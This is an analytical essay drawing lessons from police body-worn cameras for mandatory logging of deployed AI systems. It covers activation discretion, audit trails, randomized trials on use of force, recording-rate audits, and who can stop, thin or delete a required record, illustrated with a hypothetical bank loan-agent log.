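# Who controls the off switch when monitoring of deployed AI systems is mandatory: lessons from police body cameras

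## What body cameras and AI logs record

A body-worn camera is a small video and audio recorder that a police officer wears on the uniform. Department rules, and in some places state law, determine which encounters officers must record, but in most forces officers start the camera by hand, so in practice they decide whether their own conduct is recorded. Laws and contracts now similarly require organisations that use certain AI systems to log what those systems do, but someone at the organisation or the system's supplier can usually turn the log off, reduce its detail or delete it. Police forces have used officer-controlled cameras for more than a decade, and researchers have studied the results in randomized trials, audits and court disputes.

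### How a body-worn camera works

An officer normally switches the camera on at the start of a shift and leaves it in standby. In standby, most current cameras film into a temporary memory, called the pre-event buffer, that keeps only the most recent video. Axon, a large American manufacturer, lets departments set the buffer on its Body 4 camera to as much as 120 seconds. When the officer presses the event button, which police policies call activation, the camera saves the buffered video as the start of a file and keeps recording until the officer presses the button again (deactivation).

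The buffer exists because officers tend to press the button after an encounter has turned tense, when the first words or the first shove may already have happened. In a survey of American police agencies, 85.3 per cent of those with cameras had a buffer (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026, *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras*). In the usual set-up, though, the camera keeps the buffered footage only if somebody presses the button.

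At the end of the shift, the officer puts the camera in a dock, which charges it and uploads the files. About 72 per cent of the agencies with cameras store their footage with an outside cloud company. Most also require officers to tag each video by type of incident, usually by hand, which helps the department find footage later and decide what it can delete. Retention periods vary widely. Henry and colleagues asked agencies how long they would keep footage of a traffic stop that ended in a written warning. Of those agencies, 58 per cent said between a month and a year, 31 per cent said between one and five years, and 3 per cent said less than a month.

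Besides video, the camera records a log of its own events. A New York court published an example with a 2023 opinion, with the times and serial numbers removed. Axon's *Device Audit Trail* (2023) lists every press and release of a button on a separate line, and each start and stop of a recording with its cause, along with the battery level and remaining storage. After the camera is docked, the log also lists each video's upload and its deletion from the camera, clock corrections and software updates. The entries show that this camera's buffer kept pictures without sound. They also show that the officer pressed the event button three times before one recording began and five times before the next, whereas two presses were enough in a second trail from the same exhibit. A note in the margin suggests that repeated presses could indicate a malfunction. In the second trail, the officer switched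 the camera on with 9 per cent battery left, and it shut down at 2 per cent.

An audit trail like this can show whether a camera's battery died or the officer switched it off. In 2014, the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), an American association of police leaders, published an early case from Daytona Beach, Florida. The police chief there had given a camera to an officer with a history of several questionable incidents. The camera went blank in the middle of an encounter and came back on when it was over. The officer blamed a malfunction and received a new camera, which went blank a week later just before he arrested a woman. A forensic review then established that he had pressed the power button right before the camera shut off, and he resigned the next day. The review could not recover the missing footage. An audit trail may also be incomplete. According to the heading on every page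 of the New York exhibit, that report omits "confidential activity".

### Why forces bought cameras, and why few record everything

British forces tried cameras in the 2000s. American departments showed little interest until a series of widely publicised police killings, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Body-Worn Cameras Then and Now* (2025). After an officer shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, the Obama administration announced a $75 million programme to equip up to 50,000 officers, according to Seacrest and Snider's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* (2025). Adoption peaked in 2015–16 and again in 2020–22, after the death of George Floyd. Federal surveys found that 47 per cent of American police departments had cameras in 2016 and 62 per cent in 2020. In the 2025 survey by Henry and colleagues, 91.6 per cent of 699 agencies had them, but only 28 per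 cent of the agencies approached replied, and those with cameras may have been more willing to reply.

The public and the police wanted the cameras for different reasons. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, describe a public that hoped for less force, better conduct and evidence against officers who broke the rules. Officers, many of them wary at first, came to value the camera as protection against false complaints and one-sided phone videos. The findings of the 30 studies in the review were inconsistent on whether cameras changed anyone's behaviour. Both groups' hopes depend on the camera running at the right moment. The earliest American programmes had no formal rules about when to record, and officers often forgot to switch their cameras on, so departments wrote activation rules and penalties for breaking them.

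The simplest rule would have been always-on recording, in which the camera runs for the whole shift and nobody decides when to turn it on or off. Stanley (2013), in *Police Body-Mounted Cameras*, a policy paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), called this ideal for accountability alone but did not recommend it, because officers enter homes and talk to rape victims and to witnesses who fear retaliation. In New York, always-on recording would put some 30,000 cameras on the streets, with the heaviest coverage in poor and minority neighbourhoods. Officers would also be filmed chatting in the patrol car, and a supervisor could search the footage for minor faults to use against a whistleblower.

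A less drastic rule would have officers record every encounter with the public. The ACLU supported this at first. One of its attorneys, Scott Greenwood, explained to PERF that officers who must first classify an incident will sometimes fail to record one that would have cleared them. Police chiefs objected that residents would stop chatting to officers or passing on information, and that a blanket rule signals distrust of the officers. In Vacaville, California, 70 per cent of officers favoured cameras, yet a majority opposed mandatory recording of all contacts. By March 2015 the ACLU had dropped its support for the rule, largely out of concern for victims and witnesses. Storage cost is another argument against recording every encounter, since more than half of the agencies with cameras in the 2025 survey rated it a significant challenge.

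Most American departments require officers to record calls for service and enforcement encounters such as stops, searches and arrests. Officers may leave the camera off when recording would be unsafe, impossible or impractical, but they usually have to give a reason. A 2016 review of 54 policies approved by the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a funding arm of the US Justice Department, found that all of them required recording in some encounters and prohibited it in others. British policy is similar. Nottinghamshire Police require camera use to be "incident specific" and ask officers to apply common sense. These rules have changed little. PERF's *Body-Worn Cameras A Decade Later* (2023) compared 127 policies with a 2019 federal review and found only one significant change, which concerned when officers may watch their own footage. Officers therefore keep some discretion over what they record,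 partly because policy allows it and partly because they can leave the camera off even when policy requires recording.

### What a log of an AI system holds

A log is a time-stamped record of an AI system's activity, kept by the system or the software around it. A plain chatbot's log can contain only the user's input, the system's output, the time, and the model version. A fuller log adds the settings in force, including the operator's standing instructions to the model. Some systems also store the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. This text is useful evidence, but it may not be a full or accurate account of how the model arrived at its output.

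Logs for AI agents need to record much more. An agent pursues a task over many steps and acts on other systems, for example by searching a database, running a program, sending a message or handing part of the job to another agent. Each such action is a tool call, and a useful log records the tool's name, the exact request and the response. When a person has to approve a step, the log should also record who approved it and when.

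Reconstructing what an agent did is harder than checking a single answer, because the last output may rest on a mistake made ten steps earlier. An investigator cannot always find out what happened by running the task again, because the web page or database record the agent consulted may have changed, the company may have updated the model, and the same model can take a different path on a second attempt. When one agent delegates to another, the record may also be split between two companies' logs, and somebody has to match them.

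Take an imaginary bank that uses an agent to screen applications for personal loans, with a loan officer to confirm each refusal. A reasonably full log of one decision might look like this:

| Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Settings | Model version 4.1; lending rules version 12; refusals need human approval |
| 09:14:03 | Input | Application 4471: form, two payslips, three months of bank statements |
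| 09:14:05 | Tool call | Request to credit bureau; reply: no missed payments |
| 09:14:08 | Delegation | Payslips to document-checking agent; reply: employer's name differs from the form |
| 09:14:12 | Written reasoning | Name mismatch, so treat income as unverified |
| 09:14:13 | Output | Recommendation: refuse; reason: income unverified |
| 09:31:29 | Approval | Loan officer 27 opens the file |
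| 09:31:40 | Approval | Loan officer 27 confirms the refusal |
| 09:31:41 | Tool call | Refusal letter to applicant |

Suppose the applicant complains that her employer had merely changed its name. The delegation entry shows where the problem began, and the reasoning entry suggests how a mismatched name led to doubt about her income. The two approval entries show that the human check lasted eleven seconds. If the bank had kept only the application and the letter, an investigator would learn that it refused the loan but very little about why. Without the settings entry, nobody could tell which other applicants the system had assessed under the same version of the rules.

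### The off switch, and who holds it

On a camera the off switch is a button. For the purpose of comparing cameras with logs the term needs a wider sense: an off switch is any power to stop, prevent, thin, delete or leave unread a record that a rule requires. Motive plays no part in this. A bank that logs one application in ten to save money has used an off switch, and so has an officer who forgets to press record. A record can fail at five points:

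1. No rule requires it. A police policy may exempt interviews with crime victims, and the bank's duty may cover decisions on real applicants but leave out trial runs. Strictly speaking nobody has evaded anything here, but whoever writes or interprets the rule has decided that no record need exist.
2. Nobody starts it. The officer never presses the button, or an engineer puts the agent into service with the logging of tool calls turned off.
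3. It stops early. The battery dies or the officer cuts the recording mid-encounter. In the loan case, the log might break off where the agent hands the payslips to another agent.
4. Someone loses or deletes it. Every record has a retention period, the time for which its keeper must or may hold it, and a complaint can arrive after that time has run out. A tamper-evident log, built so that a later change or deletion can be detected, exposes such a loss without necessarily preventing it.
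5. Nobody reads it. Henry and colleagues note that departments cannot review all their footage, and look mainly at incidents of interest, such as those involving force or a complaint, plus a few random samples. A bank with thousands of applications a day has the same difficulty.

In policing, several parties hold these powers. The officer controls the record button. The department writes the policy, chooses the camera's settings and the retention period, and decides whether anyone faces consequences for a missing video. The camera vendor designs the defaults and often hosts the footage. An outside oversight body, such as a court, prosecutor, inspectorate or civilian review board, mostly sees what the department hands over.

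With AI logs, the system itself produces the events that are recorded. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work (here the bank), typically decides how much detail to log and who looks at it. The provider, the company that developed the system or model and put it on the market, determines what the product can log. It may also hold a second copy of the inputs and outputs on its own servers, or have agreed by contract to keep none. A regulator, such as a banking supervisor or an authority that enforces the EU's AI Act, can demand the log, but only the parts that the bank or the provider recorded and still has.

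## What trials found when officers could choose when to record

The first randomized trial seemed to confirm the public's hope that cameras would reduce police use of force. In 2012 the police in Rialto, California, a department with just over 50 frontline officers, began a year-long experiment covering nearly 1,000 shifts. On randomly chosen shifts, officers wore cameras and had to record every encounter with the public. On the other shifts, they wore no cameras. Officers reported about half as much force on the camera shifts (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016, *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*). Complaints fell by about 90 per cent from the year before the trial, but other changes in Rialto may have contributed to that drop.

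The researchers attributed the result to deterrence. Officers and suspects behave better when they know a camera is recording them, because they are more likely to be punished if they break the rules. This requires the officer to wear the camera and record the encounter, and the suspect to be aware of the camera. An officer who decides case by case whether to record removes the deterrent from every encounter left unrecorded.

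### The ten-site trial

Ariel and colleagues then ran the same design at ten sites in eight police departments, with 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. Their protocol left officers almost no choice. On camera shifts, officers had to tell people about the recording, start it as soon as they got out of the car, and continue until the situation had stabilised or the suspect was in custody. The few exceptions, agreed in advance, covered cases such as serious sexual violence and dealings with informants. The researchers counted any physical restraint beyond handcuffing as force, took the numbers from officers' own reports, and divided them by the number of arrests.

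On average, the cameras made no difference to police use of force. The standardized mean difference, which is the gap between camera and no-camera shifts divided by the typical spread in the data, was 0.021, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.089 to 0.130. But results varied between sites by more than chance would predict, with force rising at some and falling at others. Several departments had also ignored the protocol and let officers decide when to record. Ariel and colleagues had planned for this possibility and split the sites by how closely officers had followed the rules.

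| What officers did | Sites | Officers | Force on camera shifts | Standardized difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the protocol on all shifts | 3 | 160 | 37% lower | −0.346 (−0.614 to −0.077) |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, kept to the protocol on the others | 3 | 315 | 71% higher | 0.392 (0.136 to 0.647) |
| Ignored the protocol on both kinds of shift | 4 | 1,647 | No detectable difference | 0.009 (−0.127 to 0.146) |

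The paper's abstract gives four sites for the group in which officers chose when to record on camera shifts. This is probably an error, because the text and the list of sites both give three for that group, and a fourth would bring the total to eleven. The null result in the bottom row is weak evidence about the effect of discretion. Officers in that group used cameras as they liked on every shift, so camera shifts hardly differed from the others.

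### Did discretion cause the extra force?

Ariel and colleagues concluded that cameras can reduce police use of force if officers have little say over when to record, and recommended that cameras stay on for the whole shift. The split in results has influenced the debate since, but it is weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages.

The main difficulty is that the trials randomly assigned cameras to shifts within each site, but police departments decided how much choice to give their officers. Comparing shifts within a site is therefore fair, but differences between sites may not be due to discretion. A department that can get its officers to follow a research protocol for months may also supervise them more closely and act on what the videos show. Cameras might then have worked better there even if officers had been free to choose when to record.

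The samples are also small. The contrast between lower and higher force comes from six sites with 475 of the 2,122 officers. Two of the three sites that followed the protocol had 22 and 23 officers, with 134 shifts each. The third had 115 officers and made about four-fifths of the group's arrests, so the 37 per cent fall may largely reflect one police department.

The researchers also measured compliance only roughly. Their check of the camera data counted a camera shift as breaking the protocol only if officers uploaded no footage at all, so an officer who filmed one encounter and skipped nine would have passed. They also used daily logs at the two smallest sites and departments' accounts of their own practice, but "followed the protocol" does not necessarily mean that officers recorded everything.

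Ariel and colleagues speculate that force rose by 71 per cent where officers chose when to record because they started their cameras when an encounter was already turning violent. But late activation cannot explain the rise on its own, because the trial counted all reported force on a camera shift, whether or not anyone had filmed it. Starting cameras late would increase the share of videos that show force without changing the number of times officers used it.

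They also suggest that switching on a camera in a tense moment makes people more aggressive, which in turn makes the officer more aggressive. *Behind the yellow sticker* (2025) offers some support for this. In this randomized trial, some cameras carried a bright sticker to draw attention to them, and officers wearing those cameras used force at a higher rate, especially in encounters they had initiated. Police1, a trade news site, notes that officers reported their own use of force, that some in the comparison group may have announced their cameras anyway, and that the trial covered only one city. The sticker was also visible from the start of an encounter, whereas the theory concerns a camera switched on partway through.

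In the 2020 review by Lum and colleagues, assaults on officers and resistance were 32.8 per cent higher with cameras under strict recording rules and 3.8 per cent higher under loose ones, although neither increase was statistically significant. If late activation provoked people, one would expect the larger increase under loose rules, where officers had more discretion over when to record.

A third possible explanation is that cameras changed how officers reported force. An officer who has filmed a struggle is less likely to leave it out of the paperwork than an officer without a camera. Lum and colleagues judged this a probable source of bias in every study of force they reviewed. But officers who record everything should feel the same pressure to report, and reported force fell at the sites where officers followed the protocol. Changed reporting could therefore explain the difference between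 sites only if cameras at those sites also deterred force, and did so by more than they increased reporting.

The choice of measure may have contributed too. In an earlier trial in Mesa, Arizona, officers with cameras made fewer arrests. If that happened here, force per arrest would rise even if officers used no more force than before. But arrests would have to fall by about two-fifths to produce a 71 per cent rise, so this can hardly be the whole explanation.

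### What the Campbell review adds

Lum and colleagues' review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy, covered 30 studies completed by September 2019. Of these, 26 measured use of force.

To combine the studies, Lum and colleagues needed a measure that meant the same thing in each. They used ratios because the size of a standardized difference depends on whether a study counts by day, week or month. In simulated data, the same effect came out as −0.23, −0.54 or −1.45 depending on that choice. If incidents fall from 100 to 80 among officers with cameras and from 100 to 90 among officers without, the ratio is 0.80 divided by 0.90, or 0.89, which is a relative fall of 11 per cent.

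On this measure, cameras reduced force by 6.8 per cent on average, with an interval from a 19.5 per cent fall to a 7.9 per cent rise, so the data are compatible with a worthwhile reduction, no effect or a small increase. The reviewers then grouped the studies by how much discretion the department's policy gave officers, and separately by whether officers followed the study protocol, which researchers call fidelity.

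| Grouping | Studies | Change in force with cameras | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher discretion | 8 | +22.1% | −4.0% to +55.4% |
| Moderate discretion | 2 | −59.2% | −84.2% to +5.7% |
| No or low discretion | 12 | −15.8% | −30.7% to +2.3% |
| Lower fidelity | 10 | +20.1% | −1.4% to +46.2% |
| Higher fidelity | 5 | −29.2% | −46.4% to −6.5% |
| Fidelity unclear | 11 | −17.1% | −32.8% to +2.2% |

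None of the three discretion groups shows a statistically significant effect by itself, but the trend across them is significant (p = .025). The ratio rises by about 20 per cent with each step up in discretion. Lum and colleagues found no such trend for complaints, arrests or assaults. They counted this in the result's favour, since they saw no theoretical reason for discretion to affect those outcomes.

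The trend supports the modest claim that cameras tended to come with worse use-of-force figures in departments with looser recording rules. It does not establish that strict rules reduce force, because the interval for strict rules includes no change, as Lum and colleagues point out. The two studies with moderate discretion also do not fit the pattern, since they show by far the largest fall in force.

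I would not treat the review as independent confirmation of the ten-site result either.

Lum and colleagues counted the trial's ten sites as ten separate studies. Officers could choose when to record at seven of them, so those seven probably make up most of the eight high-discretion studies in the review. When the reviewers left out all ten sites, the average fall in force grew to 12.8 per cent but was still not statistically significant. They recalculated only the overall averages, not the split by discretion. They also tested eight study characteristics against four outcomes, and in about thirty tests, one or two will look significant by chance.

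The fidelity result is statistically stronger (p = .003), and the 29.2 per cent fall is significant by itself, but this result has a different weakness. Researchers who find that force went up have a reason to check whether officers broke the rules, while researchers who get the result they expected may never check. Lum and colleagues warn that the pattern may partly reflect what authors chose to report.

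### Washington, Santa Catarina and Phoenix

Strict rules and diligent recording were not enough to reduce force in Washington, DC, where police had to start recording as soon as a call came in. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) compared 1,189 officers randomly assigned cameras with 1,035 assigned none. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each. On 98 per cent of days in 2016, the department had on average at least one video for every call that an officer with a camera attended. This average can hide gaps, since three videos of one call make up for two calls with none, but the recording was clearly extensive.

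Yokum and colleagues found no detectable change in use of force or in complaints. Their best estimate for force was 74 more uses per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87, which gives an interval from roughly 97 fewer to 245 more. They found no significant effect in any of the seven police districts. They counted incidents per officer, so a change in arrests could not distort the figures as it could in the ten-site trial.

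Officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together. If a colleague's camera restrains everyone present, comparing the two groups could understate the cameras' effect. Yokum and colleagues looked for a drop in the use of force across both groups after the cameras arrived and found none.

In *Monitoring Technology*, Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2021) designed a trial around this problem in the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina. They compared dispatches, which are single calls answered by a team of officers, and counted a dispatch as having a camera if at least one officer on the team wore one. Giving cameras to 150 of 445 officers covered about 58 per cent of dispatches. Officers reported using force in 0.69 per cent of dispatches without a camera and 0.26 per cent of those with one, a reduction of 61.2 per cent. A revised version of the paper from January 2025 reports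 the same reduction.

The fall in force is large, but force was so rare that the result rests on perhaps 60 incidents. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that cameras deter only while recording, because force fell even though officers often left them off. The rules required officers to record every dispatch in which they dealt with a member of the public, but they recorded only 24 per cent of the dispatches with a camera. Even if nearly half of all dispatches involved no such contact, as Barbosa and colleagues suggest, officers recorded fewer than half of those they should have. Perhaps wearing a camera that anyone on the team might switch on was enough to reduce force.

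Consistent with that reading, the effect on force disappeared on days when the researchers withheld the cameras, and it appeared mainly when a junior officer wore the camera. The public sees the same device whoever wears it, so Barbosa and colleagues infer that the effect came at least partly from police changing their own behaviour. The effect was also concentrated in calls that dispatchers had classed as low-risk, where an encounter could still escalate or stay calm.

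Barbosa and colleagues argue that earlier trials missed such effects because of their design. When they reanalysed their data by officer, as in Washington, the fall shrank from 61.2 to 26.5 per cent. By shift, as in the ten-site trial, it was about 16 per cent and no longer significant. The comparison by shift is a little unfair to Ariel's design, in which every patrol officer was supposed to wear a camera on camera shifts, whereas in Santa Catarina about two in five dispatches had no camera even on camera days. Mixing officers with and without cameras should also shrink a reduction towards zero, but the Washington estimate was a slight, uncertain increase. The places also differ. Santa Catarina has about twice the homicide rate of the United States, and the effect there was greatest in neighbourhoods where police had used more force before the trial.

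In *A randomized controlled trial of the impact of body-worn camera activation*, Huff, Katz and Hedberg (2020) tried to separate the effect of switching a camera on from the effect of having one. They studied individual incidents involving 436 officers in Phoenix, Arizona. Incidents with an activated camera were more likely to end in force or an arrest and less likely to lead to a complaint. Being assigned a camera by itself made no difference to arrests or complaints.

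Comparing filmed and unfilmed incidents would not reliably show the cameras' effect, because officers may switch them on when they expect trouble. Huff and colleagues therefore used instrumental variable analysis. Random assignment makes some officers more likely to record for reasons unrelated to the call they are on, and the method uses only those differences in recording. It assumes that a camera affects an incident only if somebody switches it on, which the Brazilian results give some reason to doubt.

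The Phoenix trial is also harder to interpret because some officers volunteered to wear cameras and others were required to. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, the researchers first asked 144 randomly chosen officers to wear a camera, and 47 agreed. They then required 35 randomly chosen non-volunteers to wear one. For the volunteers alone, activation had no significant effect on force. The trial has an advantage over most others in that supervisors, rather than the officers involved, wrote the force reports.

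The increase was in any case only 0.10 per cent, according to *What evidence supports the use of Body Worn Cameras* (Wilson, Eaton and colleagues, 2021). Hahne (2022) reported in *Study shows policy is largest factor for police camera participation* that officers in Phoenix recorded only about 40 per cent of incidents until the department told them to start their cameras on the way to a call.

Reviews since 2020 have not settled the matter. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American research organisation, describes a later meta-analysis by Williams and colleagues that put the average fall in force at 9.6 per cent. Most of the difference from the Campbell figure comes from one study with a large effect, and researchers dispute whether that study would have met the Campbell review's standards. Wilson and colleagues assessed 52 studies of cameras in policing, health care and transport and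 rated 30 as poor and only five as good. Only 17 of the 52 reported a recording protocol, so for most of the studies readers cannot tell how much choice the people wearing the cameras had.

### Changing behaviour and keeping evidence

These use-of-force figures all concern whether cameras change what people do. Cameras are also meant to establish afterwards what people did. The College of Policing's *Body-worn cameras* (2021), a summary of the research for British police forces, treats the two as separate mechanisms and notes that the underlying studies lacked the information to test either. Even if officers in Washington behave just as they did before, a video may still show whether a particular arrest was lawful.

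Researchers know less about cameras as evidence than about their effect on police use of force. Lum and colleagues left criminal investigations and court outcomes out of their review, and reported that existing research had not addressed whether cameras strengthen police accountability. Yokum and colleagues detected no effect on whether prosecutors pursued charges or how cases ended, but their data covered only the charges at arrest, so they could not follow a case once prosecutors changed the charge. They also sorted complaints by whether investigators upheld them, did not uphold them or could not resolve them for lack of facts. If video settles disputes, fewer complaints should go unresolved, but they found no significant change in unresolved complaints.

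The Brazilian trial is more encouraging, though its evidence concerns written reports, not video. Officers at dispatches with a camera were less likely to file a report that omitted the nature of the incident. The share fell by 2.8 percentage points from 47.3 per cent. Officers recorded domestic violence in 1.6 per cent of dispatches without a camera and in 1.1 percentage points more with one, an increase of 69 per cent. Barbosa and colleagues interpret this as more diligent reporting, particularly in cases where video could help a prosecution. Some of the improvement persisted on days without cameras, but the effect on force did not.

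Complaints were the only major outcome that changed significantly in the Campbell review, falling by 16.6 per cent, and they show how easily the two purposes can be confused. Officers may have behaved better, or members of the public may have behaved better towards them. But people may also have dropped weak complaints after learning that a video existed, or kept quiet about justified ones because the recording would embarrass them too. A department cannot tell from the number of complaints which of these happened. The fall was also not clearly related to how much discretion officers had.

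The off switch affects deterrence and evidence differently. Deterrence depends on what officers expect, so it may persist despite many missing recordings as long as officers cannot be sure which encounters will end up on video. In Santa Catarina it apparently persisted with a recording rate below one half. Video evidence exists only for the encounters that are recorded, so if an officer films 95 encounters out of 100 and leaves out the five in which somebody was hurt, there is no video evidence for those five.

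The same holds for the bank's loan log. Comparing decisions made with and without the log could test whether it makes the loan officer spend more than eleven seconds on a refusal. But the applicant whose employer changed its name needs the entries for her own application, and she would need them just as much if a trial showed that logging had no effect on how carefully staff decide.

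## How often required police recordings are missing

Police officers must record certain encounters, and the recording rate is the share of those encounters for which a recording exists. Published rates range from 28 per cent to around 90 per cent, partly because forces differ in how often they record and partly because auditors count differently.

### How auditors measure the rate

An auditor needs a list of the encounters that officers should have recorded and a list of the videos they made. The first list has to come from a source other than the cameras, usually the emergency dispatch system or officers' written incident reports, because an unrecorded encounter leaves no video to count.

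*Managing Body-Worn Cameras*, a report by the Auditor-General of the Australian state of Victoria, estimates that officers failed to make required recordings 16.4 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 12.2 to 21.8). For 9.9 per cent of jobs, no officer recorded anything. As an appendix explains, the auditors matched dispatch records for March 2021 with the metadata of that month's videos, such as the time of each file. They removed the types of job that would not require a recording and split each remaining job into one entry per attending officer. They allowed some leeway on times because officers usually update the dispatch record after the job. They then drew 140 jobs at random, with 308 officer attendances, and checked the matches by hand.

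Comparing totals, as in the Washington trial, would have hidden these gaps, because Victoria had almost as many camera records that month (228,144) as dispatched jobs (228,321).

The share of missing recordings also depends on which events are counted. The Atlanta City Auditor's Office's *Performance Audit* (2018) compared 525,977 dispatched calls with seven months of video and found footage for 33 per cent. Some calls did not require video, because the caller had cancelled or only wanted directions or a cat removed from a tree. Police staff told the auditors to expect video for about 80 per cent of calls. If that estimate was right, officers recorded roughly 41 per cent of the calls they should have.

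Auditors can also miss videos that exist. Atlanta officers had to label each video with the call's case number, but they left it off 10 per cent of videos. Even if every unlabelled video belonged to a call counted as unrecorded, the share of calls recorded would rise only from 33 to about 38 per cent. In one Philadelphia district, the police supplied videos for 61 of 73 vehicle stops, and auditors found footage of three more by checking the paper reports.

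Checking only uploaded videos is the most misleading way to measure how often recordings are missing. In Philadelphia's 22nd District, auditors who started from incident reports found that 60 of 83 incidents had no video. They also watched 33 videos and found that 91 per cent captured the whole encounter and 97 per cent had the right category label (Tooley and Zajac, in *BWC Audit Report 22nd District April & June, 2025*). A reviewer who saw only those videos would have thought the district was doing well.

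For *APD Body Worn Camera Compliance Part 1*, auditors for the City of Aurora, Colorado, reviewed 100 randomly chosen videos for compliance with policy. To test whether calls had a video, they used ten videos from that review and 20 randomly chosen calls, but only the 20 calls could have revealed an encounter that nobody filmed.

Rates per officer can have the same flaw. Tooley and Zajac report that 34 of 52 officers in the 22nd District, or 65 per cent, recorded their incidents. But they counted only the officers they could see wearing cameras in the footage, so the figure excludes the 60 unfilmed incidents. If just one officer with a camera attended each of those incidents, the rate falls to about 30 per cent.

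### What recent audits found

| Police force and period | Events checked | Events with a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 22nd District, April and June 2025 | 83 incidents of many kinds | 23 (28%) |
| Philadelphia, 24th District, January 2025 | 73 vehicle stops | 64 (88%) |
| Atlanta, November 2017 to May 2018 | 525,977 dispatched calls | 171,503 (33%) |
| Atlanta, 2024 | 740,194 dispatched calls | 649,212 (88%) |

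The Philadelphia figures come from the city's Citizens Police Oversight Commission, an independent agency that audited four police districts and published its report on the 22nd District in July 2026. The auditors drew 150 incident reports at random. The police did not share 25 of them, and another 42 described incidents that did not have to be recorded, which left 83. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Police officers in North Philadelphia's 22nd District failed to record nearly three-quarters* gives rates of 62 and 73 per cent for the other two districts, the 18th and the 15th.

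The difference between the 22nd and 24th Districts is too large to be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 19 to 38 per cent for the 22nd and from about 78 to 93 per cent for the 24th. The type of incident might explain some of the difference, because in the 24th the auditors looked only at vehicle stops, and an officer who pulls over a car chooses when to do it and has time to turn on the camera. Six of the 60 unrecorded incidents in the 22nd were vehicle stops, but the audit does not give the number of stops that officers did record there, so nobody can compare the two districts on stops alone.

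Officers in Philadelphia's 24th District usually started a recording but often did not record the whole encounter. In Tooley and Zajac's *BWC Audit Report 24th District January, 2025*, 46 of 119 videos missed part of the encounter. Officers stopped 33 videos too early and started 19 too late, including six with both problems. The city's rules require officers who switch off their cameras before an incident ends to say why aloud, and officers did so in two of the 33 videos that stopped too early.

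Atlanta improved a great deal between its two audits. The *Performance Audit* (2025) by the Atlanta City Auditor's Office found video for 88 per cent of dispatched calls in 2024. Police staff had once expected 80 per cent, so either their estimate was too low or officers now also film calls that do not require it. By then the department had issued cameras in all its patrol zones, and the new models had longer battery life and could start automatically in some situations.

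The recordings also improved. In 2018, auditors watched 150 randomly chosen videos and found that officers had started 61 per cent and stopped 47 per cent according to policy. They estimated that between 30 and 46 per cent of all videos met both requirements. In the 2025 audit, 79 per cent of sampled videos did. Officers had started the rest late, stopped them early or otherwise mishandled them.

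In Suffolk County, on Long Island, the Human Rights Commission monitors how the police department's Internal Affairs Bureau investigates complaints. Between June 2025 and May 2026, it found that officers had broken the camera rules in 179 of 336 cases (53 per cent), up from 83 of 268 (31 per cent) the year before (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Suffolk officers fail to comply with body camera policies in increasing numbers*). The most common violation was switching off the sound, followed by switching off the camera or never starting it.

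Lou Civello, president of the Suffolk police union, objected that the report cited only 179 of the tens of thousands of interactions officers had that year. He is right that 53 per cent is not the failure rate for all police work, since encounters that lead to complaints are unusual. Dividing 179 by the total number of interactions would not give that rate either, because the commission did not check the encounters that led to no complaint.

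The increase from the previous year is also hard to interpret. In 2025, Newsday reported that Internal Affairs had agreed to treat failure to activate a camera as a separate allegation of misconduct. That change alone may have led investigators to document violations they previously would not have.

### Who records, and when

In *To activate, or not to activate?*, Oglesby-Neal, Peterson and Lawrence (2024) studied which encounters officers record, using a much larger sample of 1,066,112 "officer-events" involving 1,052 officers in Milwaukee. An officer-event is one officer's part in one event, so a call attended by three officers counts three times. Officers recorded 41.5 per cent of calls for service and 44.1 per cent of activities they started themselves, such as traffic stops. Some of the events probably required no recording, so these figures are not quite compliance rates.

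Milwaukee officers were more likely to record calls about crimes against people than calls about other crimes or non-criminal matters. They also recorded traffic stops more often than other activities they initiated. Events that ended in a warning, citation, detention or arrest were recorded more often than other events. Officers in Phoenix recorded about 75 per cent of violent and property-related incidents but 60 per cent of stops and other calls.

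This is evidence against the suspicion that officers mainly switch their cameras off when something serious happens, but it does not address the cases that matter most for accountability. An officer investigating an assault usually wants the video because it may help convict the suspect, but he may feel differently about a video of himself punching someone. *Activate Compliance*, a study of a ten-month pilot, describes an early concern that officers would leave cameras off when an intervention might not "look good". It found that activation depended on the type of encounter and the officer's experience and gender.

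The Phoenix figures come from 146,601 incidents between May 2017 and November 2018, which Katz and Huff (2023) analysed in *The Achilles Heel of Police Body-Worn Cameras*. They considered department policy the most important factor. The recording rate rose from 40 to 73 per cent once officers had to start recording on the way to a call.

The timing complicates this explanation. The department announced the new rule in August 2017, but the rule took effect only in February 2018. According to *Departmental policies key to police officers' decisions to activate body-worn cameras* (2022), a summary of the study, activation increased compared with the original policy by 315 per cent after the announcement and by 295 per cent after the rule took effect. These percentages presumably refer to odds, since going from 40 to 73 per cent multiplies the odds by about four. Officers were therefore activating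 their cameras more often months before the rule required it. Perhaps they adopted the rule early, or noticed that their superiors had begun to care. Katz and Huff do not claim that the policy caused the increase. Katz told Hahne that the rate was about 90 per cent by May 2022.

Individual officers differ even more than departments. Lawrence, McClure and colleagues followed 40 officers in Anaheim, California, during their first six months with cameras in 2015 (*Activation of Body-Worn Cameras*, 2019). At least one officer recorded nothing, while the highest individual average activation rate was 72 per cent. The group's average rose from 3 to 54 per cent over the six months. In a later study of 149 officers, individual rates ranged from 0 to 88 per cent of calls (*An Officer-Level Examination of the Prevalence and Correlates of Police Body-Worn Camera*, 2024).

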